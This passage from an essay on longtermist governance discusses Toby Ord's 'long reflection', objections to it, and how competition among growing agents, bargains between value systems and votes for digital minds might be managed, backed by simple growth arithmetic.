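A controller can also make mistakes permanent, even if it means well. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then take time to decide what it wants before transforming the universe. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which describes a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years spent working out what is ultimately of value.

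Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, lists suggested lengths for the long reflection, from centuries to millions of years. His main objection is that many small choices add up within decades to changes that are practically impossible to undo. He argues that a government would need far more control over ordinary life to prevent such changes for centuries than to prevent a nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could make it last forever.

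One defender of the idea replied that the reflection could allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse. The answer was that almost anything except extinction can be reversed with enough effort, so someone would still have to decide which changes are too hard to reverse. A ban on claiming other galaxies would be more practical, since settlers might be able to defend what they had claimed, and the ban would leave most of ordinary life free to change.

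Restrictions might also harm the thinking they are meant to protect. The essay *the long reflection as the great stagnation* raises the concern that a halt to physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

*For A Deep Reflection*, a more recent proposal, calls for a much shorter wait, arguing that advanced AI could do more thinking in a few years than humans could in a thousand. It argues for waiting on the grounds that every past society would have taken terrible mistakes into space. A few centuries ago people might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and today they might spread factory farming. One reader answered that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience, and preferred to reflect while expanding. The reader also pointed out that humanity could die out while it waits. If that risk were 0.1 per cent per century,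 waiting a thousand years would lose 1 per cent of the future on average, but waiting a hundred thousand would lose 63 per cent.

Even a short period of reflection needs enforcement, because the same AI that speeds up thinking may also speed up growth. If everyone agrees to stop growing for five years and one group cheats, that group ends up 16 per cent larger in an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, but 32 times as large in one that doubles every year. Letting everyone grow during the reflection would remove the incentive to cheat. Selection would still favour agents without costly moral commitments, but only slightly over so short a period. If moral agents started with half the economy and grew 10 per cent more slowly than their rivals, their share would fall to 41 per cent by the time their rivals had doubled five times.

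### Bargains between value systems

Forethought doubts that reflection would bring everyone to the same moral view. It thinks the most likely route to a future close to the best possible one is trade and compromise between people with different values, if some of them care about what is good and conditions are right.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, suggests one such bargain. Present human values would govern the nearby part of space, and distant regions would go to whatever produces the most value. Both sides could give up very little. If "nearby" means within 1 per cent of the distance that settlers can reach, it contains a millionth of the reachable volume.

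The blogger would let AI systems make most of the important decisions once they had passed tests on smaller tasks and shown that they could revise their values for good reasons. If there is no moral truth to discover, the blogger would have them decide like a parliament, where each moral view gets seats in proportion to the share of people who would hold it after careful reflection.

One suggested way to limit competition is to give digital minds political rights, since there could be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. But if every copy gets a vote, whoever makes the most copies wins elections, so selection for rapid growth would decide who controls the government meant to restrain it. Limiting the number of copies, or giving all copies of one mind a single shared vote, would reduce this danger.

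These bargains suit agents that want different things or care about different places. A pure maximizer wants all of space and doesn't care which part it gets first, so it has little reason to trade except to avoid a war.

### How much control is enough

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least where pure maximizers are involved. When someone observed that this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he agreed that he hadn't departed far from that model. He said the right mix of control and freedom may be a boring but true answer.

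Partial measures can achieve a lot if the economy doubles only a limited number of times. Moral agents who start with half of all resources and a 10 per cent handicap need only reduce the handicap to 3.6 per cent to keep a quarter of resources after 44 doublings. By the author's arithmetic, this takes a tax of 3.2 per cent at first, which falls to 1.6 per cent as their share falls to a quarter. The tax could end once every resource had an owner, if property was secure. Reaching that point would take about a thousand years in an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, and 44 years in one that doubles annually.

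Even imperfect prevention may also work better than Bostrom suggests. *For A Deep Reflection* puts the number of star systems that humanity might transform at a sextillion (10²¹). If each star is like the Sun, energy use would have to double about 114 times from today's level to match their total output. Suppose prevention holds maximizers to a millionth of all resources at the start. If moral agents have a handicap of 10 per cent, the maximizers would have only about 0.6 per cent of resources when every star was in use, but with a handicap of 30 per cent, they would have nearly everything.

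Those figures assume that the maximizers can't steal, recruit others or travel faster. A society that relied on prevention would have to stop all three, but might not need to control everyone's growth.
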